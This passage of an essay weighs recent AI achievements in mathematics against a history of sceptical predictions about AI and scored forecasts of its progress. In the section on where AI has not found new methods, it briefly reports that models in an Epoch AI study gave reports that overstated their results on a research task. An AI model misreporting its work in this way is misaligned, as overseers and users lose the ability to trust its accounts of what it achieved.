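because an expert without the hint could try all 2^k possible hints. With a 10-bit hint there are 1,024 possibilities, and with a 40-bit hint there are about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, useful hints would be to look for a counterexample, to generalize Erdős's grid, and to use larger and larger number systems with small primes. Gowers guesses that these hints are short in total, and that a celebrated human proof about a related problem, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need much longer ones. He calls this wild speculation, but the measure has the advantage of treating people and machines alike.

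Gowers was also relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Later results make luck a less convincing explanation. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which holds that if a map built from polynomials changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse it. Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Something must have guided the search, though it could have been a known method.

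AI does not seem to depend on counterexamples either. Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

Some of OpenAI's October proofs also took a different route from earlier attempts. One concerns whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. They had hoped to extend that result to fractions using a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues report that the model's 62-page proof does not need such a formula. In another paper, the model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis by using a new sieve (a method for counting primes) and making two existing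 methods compatible. For numbers up to 10¹⁶, this result limits the error in the count of primes to roughly 10¹⁴, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10⁸.

It is hard to judge how the model arrived at these ideas, because OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

### Whether human proofs would pass the same test

In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) objects that people gave the AI systems both the problems and the history of work on them. He still regards the results as a real achievement, but thinks mathematics suits machines because it follows formal rules.

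Frank is right about who supplied the problems and the earlier work, but most human proofs also address problems that others posed and build on others' work. Pierre de Fermat stated his Last Theorem in the seventeenth century, and other mathematicians later showed that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles proved enough of that conjecture to establish the theorem, using many tools that others had developed. Nobody concludes from this that Wiles only repeated earlier mathematics, though his proof would fail a test that excluded any proof of someone else's conjecture or any proof that used known tools.

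Still, a language model can draw on more earlier work than a person can, since it may have trained on nearly everything published in a field. Wood points out that the model's original paper on unit distances did not properly credit closely related ideas. If a person omitted such references, mathematicians would normally assume that the person did not know the work and had found the ideas independently, but they can't assume this about a model.

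The research organisation Epoch AI therefore sets a stricter standard, counting a problem as "solved by AI" only if the AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It excluded one solution because an author said that drawing a sharp line between human and AI reasoning would be practically impossible. This is a sensible rule for measuring what AI can do alone. By this rule, the unit distance result has a much better claim to being solved by AI than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge guided. But the rule doesn't help the repetition argument much, because a joint discovery can still contain an idea that came from the model.

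Other critics think that solving problems is the wrong test. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem from his own research that was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding concepts that could express it. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) similarly distinguishes working through a checklist of known problems from an open-ended process whose direction depends on human purposes and experience.

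Proving a famous conjecture does not necessarily show that an AI system can invent a field of mathematics. Few mathematicians have invented one either, and many respected papers use existing concepts to solve problems that someone else posed. Critics who say that AI lacks an ability that people have need to compare its work with what mathematicians usually do, as well as with the most original work in history.

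AI results can also lead people to new mathematics. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), a human follow-up that cites the unit distance work, disproved another conjecture. The mathematician Thomas Bloom thinks his field learned something from the unit distance result about how useful number theory can be, though the result did not provide the new geometric tools that a proof of the unit distance conjecture would probably have required.

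### Where AI has not found new methods

AI has done much worse in some tests that ask for a new method instead of a proof. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

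This failure is a useful counterweight to the mathematical results because the lack of a check can't explain it. Experiments can show whether a training method works, but each one takes time and money, so a model can test far fewer ideas than when it writes proofs. The newer models' results also suggest that having the right idea in the training data is not enough, because a researcher must still make it work.

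In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the study dates from July, before most of the mathematical results.

Even in mathematics, a new result does not always require a new method. An elliptic curve is a type of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of solutions in fractions is. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). Nobody had found these curves before, but the searches used a technique that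 the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, so the results fit the description of AI as a tireless user of human methods.

### A test in the laboratory

Frank argues that success in mathematics has limited implications for other sciences, because scientists have to learn from a messy physical world. Protein design partly tests this claim. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of length 100. It is therefore easy to write down a sequence that has never existed, but much harder to find one that binds to a chosen target, and only a laboratory test can show whether it does.

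OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). A random sequence would almost never bind, so the systems that produced the designs had useful information about proteins that nobody had made. However, specialized biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result was not due to the general-purpose models alone.

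## Confident predictions of what AI could not do

About twenty years ago, many computer scientists who doubted that AI would soon take over the world said they would start to worry once it solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Aaronson, who recalls saying things like this, changed his mind as the results came in. He now complains of a "neverending shell game" in which critics deny that AI will do something and then, once it has, say that nobody ever denied it. To find out how often this happens, we need the predictions people made beforehand, in their own words, with the reasons and deadlines they gave.

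The table summarizes six cases. The chess master David Levy made a bet with AI researchers. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for a British funding body. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut talked about Go to *The New York Times*, and the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane discussed driving in *The New Division of Labor*. The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet about the exams he gave his university students.

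| Who and when | Prediction or verdict | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Levy, 1968 | No program would beat him in a chess match | 1978 | Right |
| James Lighthill, 1973 | No part of AI had had "the major impact that was then promised" | None | Fair at the time |
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | Programs that can beat anyone at chess "will not be exclusively chess players" | None | Wrong in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion |
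| Piet Hut, 1997 | "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" | About a century | Wrong in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol |
| Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, 2004 | For a left turn across traffic, it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" | None | Wrong about driving, perhaps right about rules |
| Bryan Caplan, 2023 | No AI would get an A on five of six of his exams | January 2029 | Still running, but GPT-4 got an A within three months |

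### Limits of a method

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, thought his colleagues were pursuing an unattainable goal. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy named John who finds his toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator may need a different word for each. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out that John's pen is a playpen.

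His reason was that readers use their knowledge of the world. They know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen, although the story doesn't mention size. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped start the field, had suggested that a program could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, because they already know what the text leaves out.

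Colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, since people infer facts they have never stored. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine. He accepted that a machine might one day make such inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so when a person would.

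Bar-Hillel also warned that partial success could be misleading. If a program settles the meaning of all but four words in a twenty-word sentence, and each of those four still has three possible translations, the sentence has 3⁴, or 81, possible translations, down from tens of thousands. The program has ruled out most of the possibilities but still can't determine which of the 81 is right. He expected the last 20 per cent of the problem to take many times the effort of the first 80, with a few per cent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

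He still wanted computers to produce drafts for human editors, and in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* he considered such a partly mechanized system attainable in the near future. Masterman (1959), who had seen an early version of the argument, responded by defending a more modest goal, translation that was fully automatic but only "reasonably idiomatic".

For decades, Bar-Hillel seemed to be right. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, and the government stopped funding the research. But today's language models handle his story easily. They learn from an enormous amount of training text what people keep in toy boxes and where small children play, so they have something close to the encyclopedia that he thought absurd. Bar-Hillel was right that the surrounding words are not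 enough, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write the missing knowledge into the machine as facts and rules of inference.

The paper therefore contains two predictions. The first, that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not arrive "in the foreseeable future", held for about half a century. The second, that no imaginable program could understand the sentence about the pen, was wrong. He had good evidence for the first, but he based the second on the programs that people could imagine in 1960.

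The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a broader argument of the same kind in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. He reported that a chess program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Many later accounts misreport this as a claim that no computer could ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote in 1965. This was embarrassing for Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

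Dreyfus was good at checking what AI programs had really done. One reviewer had written that a program proved the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle equal in a way that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around the year 300. (OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2025 with Erdős problems whose solutions were already in the literature.) He also followed how the reputation of a chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon grew. They had called it "good in the opening" before they had finished removing its bugs. Wiener was soon telling philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies until some way into the middle game.

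Dreyfus explained these disappointments by arguing that people don't think by working through explicit rules. A chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before considering any particular move. Dreyfus called this "fringe consciousness", and added that people can also separate what matters from what doesn't and can tolerate ambiguity. A program without these abilities has to count out possibilities. In chess, with 30 legal moves on each turn, looking four turns ahead means about 800,000 lines of play, and six means more than 700 million. He concluded that significant progress on activities that need these human abilities "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example.

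Dreyfus underestimated how well a computer could play chess by counting through possible moves. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. Go has too many possibilities for that approach, and AlphaGo succeeded with a method closer to what Dreyfus had described, in which a network picked out promising moves before the search began. But AlphaGo was a different sort of program running on digital computers, not the different sort of machine Dreyfus had in mind.

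Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He noted that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer that follows hand-written rules. On that reading, Dreyfus was right. In 1961, the information theorist Claude Shannon had similarly guessed that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today", in which no single component has a job that anyone can easily describe. That description fits neural networks well, except that engineers build them in software.

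Dreyfus was less careful on other occasions. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) reports that he argued in 1967 that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 ping-pong matches against people. Dreyfus also lost a game of chess to a program called MacHack, and The New York Review of Books says he admitted the loss.

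Frank Levy and Richard Murnane doubted that computers could drive for a similar reason. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to take account of the other cars, pedestrians, signals and road surface all at once, and nobody can write down how. Their book came out in 2004, when the best vehicle in a 142-mile desert race for driverless cars travelled less than eight miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a similar race. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has sold rides in cars without drivers since 2020. Engineers never found a complete set of rules for driving. They trained networks on examples instead, and the networks found weights that the engineers could not have specified, as Samuel's checkers program had done for him.

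Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, applied this kind of reasoning to language models in a podcast interview in January 2022. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves with it, but no text explains this. He concluded that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer such questions.

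LeCun's premise may have been nearly true, since people seldom write down that things on a table move with it. But much text depends on that fact. A story in which a waiter wheels in a trolley and then lifts a cake off it makes sense only if the cake moved with the trolley. Ordinary stories contain evidence of physics in the same way that Brahe's records contained evidence of laws he never stated. LeCun's example may have become part of the training data after the interview, which might explain a correct answer about his table, but not correct answers about trolleys, trays and sledges.

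### Tasks thought to need general intelligence

Hofstadter had a different reason for doubting that a program that only played chess would ever be champion. He thought that playing at the highest level drew on so much of the mind that only a generally intelligent program could do it. He imagined that such a program, if asked for a game, might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, later beat the world champion.

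Some of the field's most optimistic founders had the same belief about chess. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought understanding great chess would reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour. The researchers concluded that general intelligence might arrive soon because chess looked manageable, while Hofstadter expected chess to take a long time because general intelligence looked hard. Both were wrong because a machine could play chess extremely well without most of what people use to play it.

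Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a similar mistake about mathematics and has explained it unusually clearly. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, that by 2030 no AI could write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those published that year in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu put up $250 and Litt agreed to pay $750 if he lost. At those odds, Litt would expect to make money only if he thought the chance of such a paper was below 25 per cent.

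Litt did think it quite likely that AI would be involved in such a paper by 2030, and he expected models to do high-quality research within a couple of decades. By February 2026 he had changed his mind about the date. "I now expect to lose this bet," he wrote in a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August, after OpenAI published ten new results. The *Annals* had not yet accepted a paper written by an AI, but he expected it to do so very soon.

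When he made the bet, Litt had noticed that the models had far more mathematical knowledge than any person but weren't doing the excellent research that a person with that knowledge almost certainly would. He concluded that they lacked some important abilities. He told Be Giant that some of these were easier to acquire than he had expected, and that others were unnecessary because the models' other strengths made up for them. He had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In August 2026 he still thought that the models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

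François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, tried to design a test that a system could not pass through narrow skill alone. Each of his ARC puzzles, published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so memorizing earlier solutions doesn't help much. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

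For five years, language models did badly on ARC. Chollet argued that they mostly retrieved and combined patterns from their training, and in 2024 he called them an "off-ramp" on the path to general intelligence. That June he helped launch a prize of more than $1 million for progress on the test. In December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent under a limit on computing costs and 87.5 per cent with far more computing. GPT-4o, released earlier that year, had scored about 5 per cent. Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance and told people to update their intuitions about AI. He suggested that o3 succeeded because it searched through many lines of reasoning instead of producing the first one.

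He then released a harder version of the test in March 2025. Models started close to zero on it and could solve most of it within a year. By then he was working on a third version, made of small games without instructions. Chollet had never said that solving ARC would amount to general intelligence, so the new versions didn't change his standard. He has said that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, a new test that meets both conditions is evidence that something is still missing, but it doesn't show how long the gap will last. The gap closed much faster on the second version than on the first.

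### Failures that did not last

Hut correctly pointed out that in 1997 a reasonably intelligent person could learn Go and beat every existing program within a few months. But the weakness of those programs was poor evidence about how well programs would play fifty years later, because the methods that eventually worked had not yet been tried on Go at any scale.

Caplan's evidence went out of date much faster. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT a midterm exam from his labour economics course, and it got a D. Unimpressed, he bet that AI would not start earning As within six years. In March the newer GPT-4 took the same exam and got an A. Caplan had a long record of winning public bets, but he made no excuses. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, and that "GPT-4 is the wolf".

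The exam questions might have leaked into GPT-4's training data, which would have made its first A less impressive, but it also got an A on a midterm that Caplan wrote afterwards. His original test was a reasonable way to find out what ChatGPT could do, but he couldn't infer from a single grade how fast the next model would improve.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks worded his claim more cautiously. In an essay on mistakes in predicting AI, Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could then understand a one-page computer program as well as a student after one month of a first programming class. He was right about programs at the time, but he used the comparison to argue that AI was "a long way" from writing AI systems better than people do. Eight years later, he described writing programs from instructions in ordinary language as one of the more consistently successful uses of language models. His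 comparison was a poor guide to how long programs would take to catch up with the student.

Perhaps the most serious mistake of this kind concerned mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the wave of results in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025. According to Todd, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Ten months later, a model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents produced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

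After OpenAI released its hundreds of results in October, Marcus objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the company had not disclosed the model's design, training or failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever". His complaint about secrecy is fair, and so is his question about generality, since AI had done much worse when asked to invent a training method. But neither point makes Schmidt's forecast a fantasy, because he had predicted progress in mathematics and AI made that progress.

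### Gary Marcus's bets

Marcus deserves a closer look because he has committed himself to more dated predictions than almost any other critic of AI. In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, responded with an offer to bet $100,000, and listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

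- watch a film and accurately explain what is going on
- read a novel and "reliably answer questions" about its plot and characters
- "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen"
- "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language
- turn "arbitrary proofs" from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win the bet if AI could do at least three of the tasks. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three, and labeled this a later clarification. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, raised the stakes after others had joined in, but Musk never replied.

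Part of Marcus's reasoning was a version of the repetition argument. He described the deep learning in Tesla's cars as "a kind of glorified hash-table-like lookup", meaning that it mostly retrieved stored answers. In his view, this was why the cars struggled with rare events, such as a jet parked in front of them. He did not think the problem was unsolvable, but he thought the field would have to invent new methods and combine them with deep learning, and that seven years was probably too short. This claim about methods and dates is much easier to defend than a claim about what machines can never do. The combination of language models with proof checkers resembles the hybrid systems he has recommended for years.

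On 30 December 2024 Marcus found someone who would bet against him, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on a panel of judges and ten tasks, leaving out cooking and other physical work. Besides the tasks involving films, novels, code and proofs, AI would have to write accurate obituaries and persuasive legal briefs, and learn almost any new video game within hours. The last three tasks were to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

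At these odds, Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent confident of winning for the bet to be worth making on financial grounds alone. In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance. The terms help Marcus because AI can fail only two tasks, so it must succeed at one or more of the three that require a prize-winning book, screenplay or discovery. Marcus would still win if AI did all seven of the other tasks, which very few people could do.

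Some of the tasks also need a judge because their wording is so open to interpretation. For example, it is unclear whether a model answers questions about a novel "reliably" if it gets 98 out of 100 right. "Bug-free" is precise but extremely demanding. If a programmer makes one mistake in every 10,000 lines on average, a 10,000-line program would have no mistakes only about 37 per cent of the time. At one mistake per 1,000 lines, a program of that length would have none about once in 22,000 attempts. A critic could therefore point to a single bug as proof of failure long after AI had become better at programming than nearly everyone.

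In early September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. That count already looked harsh. Later that month OpenAI's agents converted their Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, which made proof conversion the hardest task to call unsolved. But in a clarification to the terms of the bet, Marcus and Brundage proposed testing a system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and counting only 20 out of 20 as success. Converting a proof that the same system has just written is a narrower achievement, though a model that can do it for a Millennium problem should not be far from passing.

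Marcus has also scored himself over shorter periods. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he reviewed his earlier forecasts and admitted that he had been "flat out wrong" to doubt that investors would give OpenAI another large sum. A year later, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He had predicted that AGI would not arrive, that humanoid robots would remain far less capable than the hype suggested, and that few radiologists would lose their jobs to AI.

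That is a good score, but at least nine of the 17 predictions were that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, hallucinations (false statements that models make up) and light regulation in the United States. Such predictions are usually right over one year. Several had no threshold, so it is hard to say what would have made them wrong. For example, "Reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI" would still be true if models made half as many mistakes, or a tenth as many.

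LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a prediction that is even harder to score. They wrote in the magazine *Noema* in August 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", but they did not say how close an approximation would count. Most leading models have since learned from images and rewards as well as text, so if one seems intelligent, they can say that it was not trained on language alone. The prediction about the object on the table was much more useful, because anyone could type in the question and check the answer.

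### Sceptics who were right

David Levy's bet is a good model for a sceptical prediction. In Edinburgh in 1968, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said that a program would beat Levy, then Scottish chess champion, within ten years. Levy bet that it wouldn't, and several other researchers later joined McCarthy's side. In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, by 3½ points to 1½. He based the bet on how well he and the programs played, and didn't need to believe that machines could never play good chess. He was also wise to include a deadline, since a program called Deep Thought beat him by four games to none in 1989.

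Marcus was right for similar reasons about several of Musk's deadlines. In 2022 Marcus guaranteed that Tesla would not ship cars that could drive themselves anywhere, in any conditions, that year or the next. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any individual person by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor had offered to raise the bet to $10 million. Musk didn't accept, and his prediction failed. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027.

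Lighthill's verdict was also reasonable for 1973. Programs that did well on simplified problems usually failed on realistic ones, and by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had become more cautious about human-level machines. The British government used the report as a basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. The report described the field fairly, but the government's response was harmful, because a lack of results can be a reason to change methods as well as a reason to stop. Lighthill's doubts about general-purpose robots have lasted better than most. In September 2026 Brooks told Marcus that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1 per cent as productive as a person.

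Brooks has made his doubts easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to track them for 32 years. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) came a quarter of the way through that period. In early 2025 he added five predictions for the following ten years. In his 2017 essay he quoted Arthur C. Clarke's remark that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong", and added that he should probably be wary of this himself.

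Brooks has applied the same scrutiny to a much older piece, a magazine column (Brooks, 1988, *AI*) that gave two examples of inflated hopes. One was a 1949 book that imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and the other was a Stanford professor's supposed prediction in 1962 that people would soon talk to neural networks in English instead of programming computers. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he acknowledged that machines now work as stenographers and translators, and that people now program computers by talking to neural networks.

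Brooks still thinks he was right to call the predictions unwarranted when people made them. The machines that now translate are about 100 billion times as fast as those of 1949, and today's language models have more than a billion times as many adjustable weights as the 1,500 that the professor, Bernard Widrow, planned to use. But Brooks also reread Widrow's paper and admitted that he had exaggerated its claim when he accused Widrow of overstating. Widrow had written only that people would teach such a machine "with the language of men, not with machine language".

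## How scored forecasts of AI progress have done

Famous predictions are a poor sample of what people expected, because people mostly repeat the ones that went badly wrong. Forecasting researchers avoid this by choosing the questions, deadlines and forecasters in advance and then counting every answer.

They often mark the answers with the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability − outcome)²

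The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. One who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics or superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that they made their forecasts between June and October, so they finished just before ChatGPT came out.

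The organisers asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. They also did much better than expected on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

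| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If these results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But a better language model tends to do better on all four, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

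The superforecasters were too optimistic about at least one new technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Their accuracy had no clear connection with how dangerous they thought the coming decades would be.

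### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as transcribing speech or folding laundry as well as people do. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later and judged that AI had managed ten of the tasks. The researchers' probabilities had implied that it would manage about nine by then.

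The forecasters' Brier score was 0.21, only a little better than if they had said 50 per cent every time. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted times by 1.2 or 1.5 would have worsened the score to between 0.24 and 0.29, so they had no obvious overall bias towards expecting progress too early or too late. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

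Their forecasts about mathematics have held up less well. The researchers gave AI a 10 per cent chance of producing and proving top-level theorems within ten years, and an even chance within 50. By 2026, around the end of the ten-year period, AI was proving important theorems, although people still chose most of the problems.

The December 2024 survey missed by much more. Todd reports that it polled more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey.

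Small changes in a question can change such dates a lot. In 2016, when AI Impacts asked when AI would have an even chance of being able to write a top-forty song, the median answer was ten years. When it asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 27.5 per cent, not the 50 per cent that would match the first answer. A single median date therefore makes opinion look more definite than it is.

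Forecasters on Metaculus expected faster progress in mathematics, but their forecasts were still far too slow. Their median date in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, with a 26.5 per cent chance before 2030. Only 17 people answered, and the question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, which could happen long after the problem is solved. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 forecasters gave AI a 40 per cent chance of solving the next Millennium problem. That question had no fixed year, so someone could have answered yes while expecting no solution until 2054.

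### An expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. It surveys 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds.

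One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems like those a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. The best models at the time were solving 19 per cent of them. The median expert expected 75 per cent by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 per cent. Only 23 per cent of the experts expected 90 per cent or more. According to Todd, AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

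The panel also gave a median 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30 per cent or less, and another quarter said at least 81 per cent. Because the event happened, the 60 per cent forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, which doesn't depend on how early it happened. But if the chance were the same every year, 60 per cent by 2040 would mean only about 6 per cent in the first year.

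Todd was on the panel and gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected, but it reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, he forecast 23 per cent by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53 per cent a year early.

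Even frequent surveys can quickly go out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In the spring of 2026 the highest result for any model was 1.5 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

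In the same survey, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and superforecasters changed their minds more. Most experts still thought artificial general intelligence was a long way off. They gave an 80 per cent chance that a majority of the panel would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, their median date was 2050.

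Murphy and colleagues write that the average expert in LEAP gave a 23 per cent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, and this figure is widely quoted. But according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, experts were asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that such a scenario had come about. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

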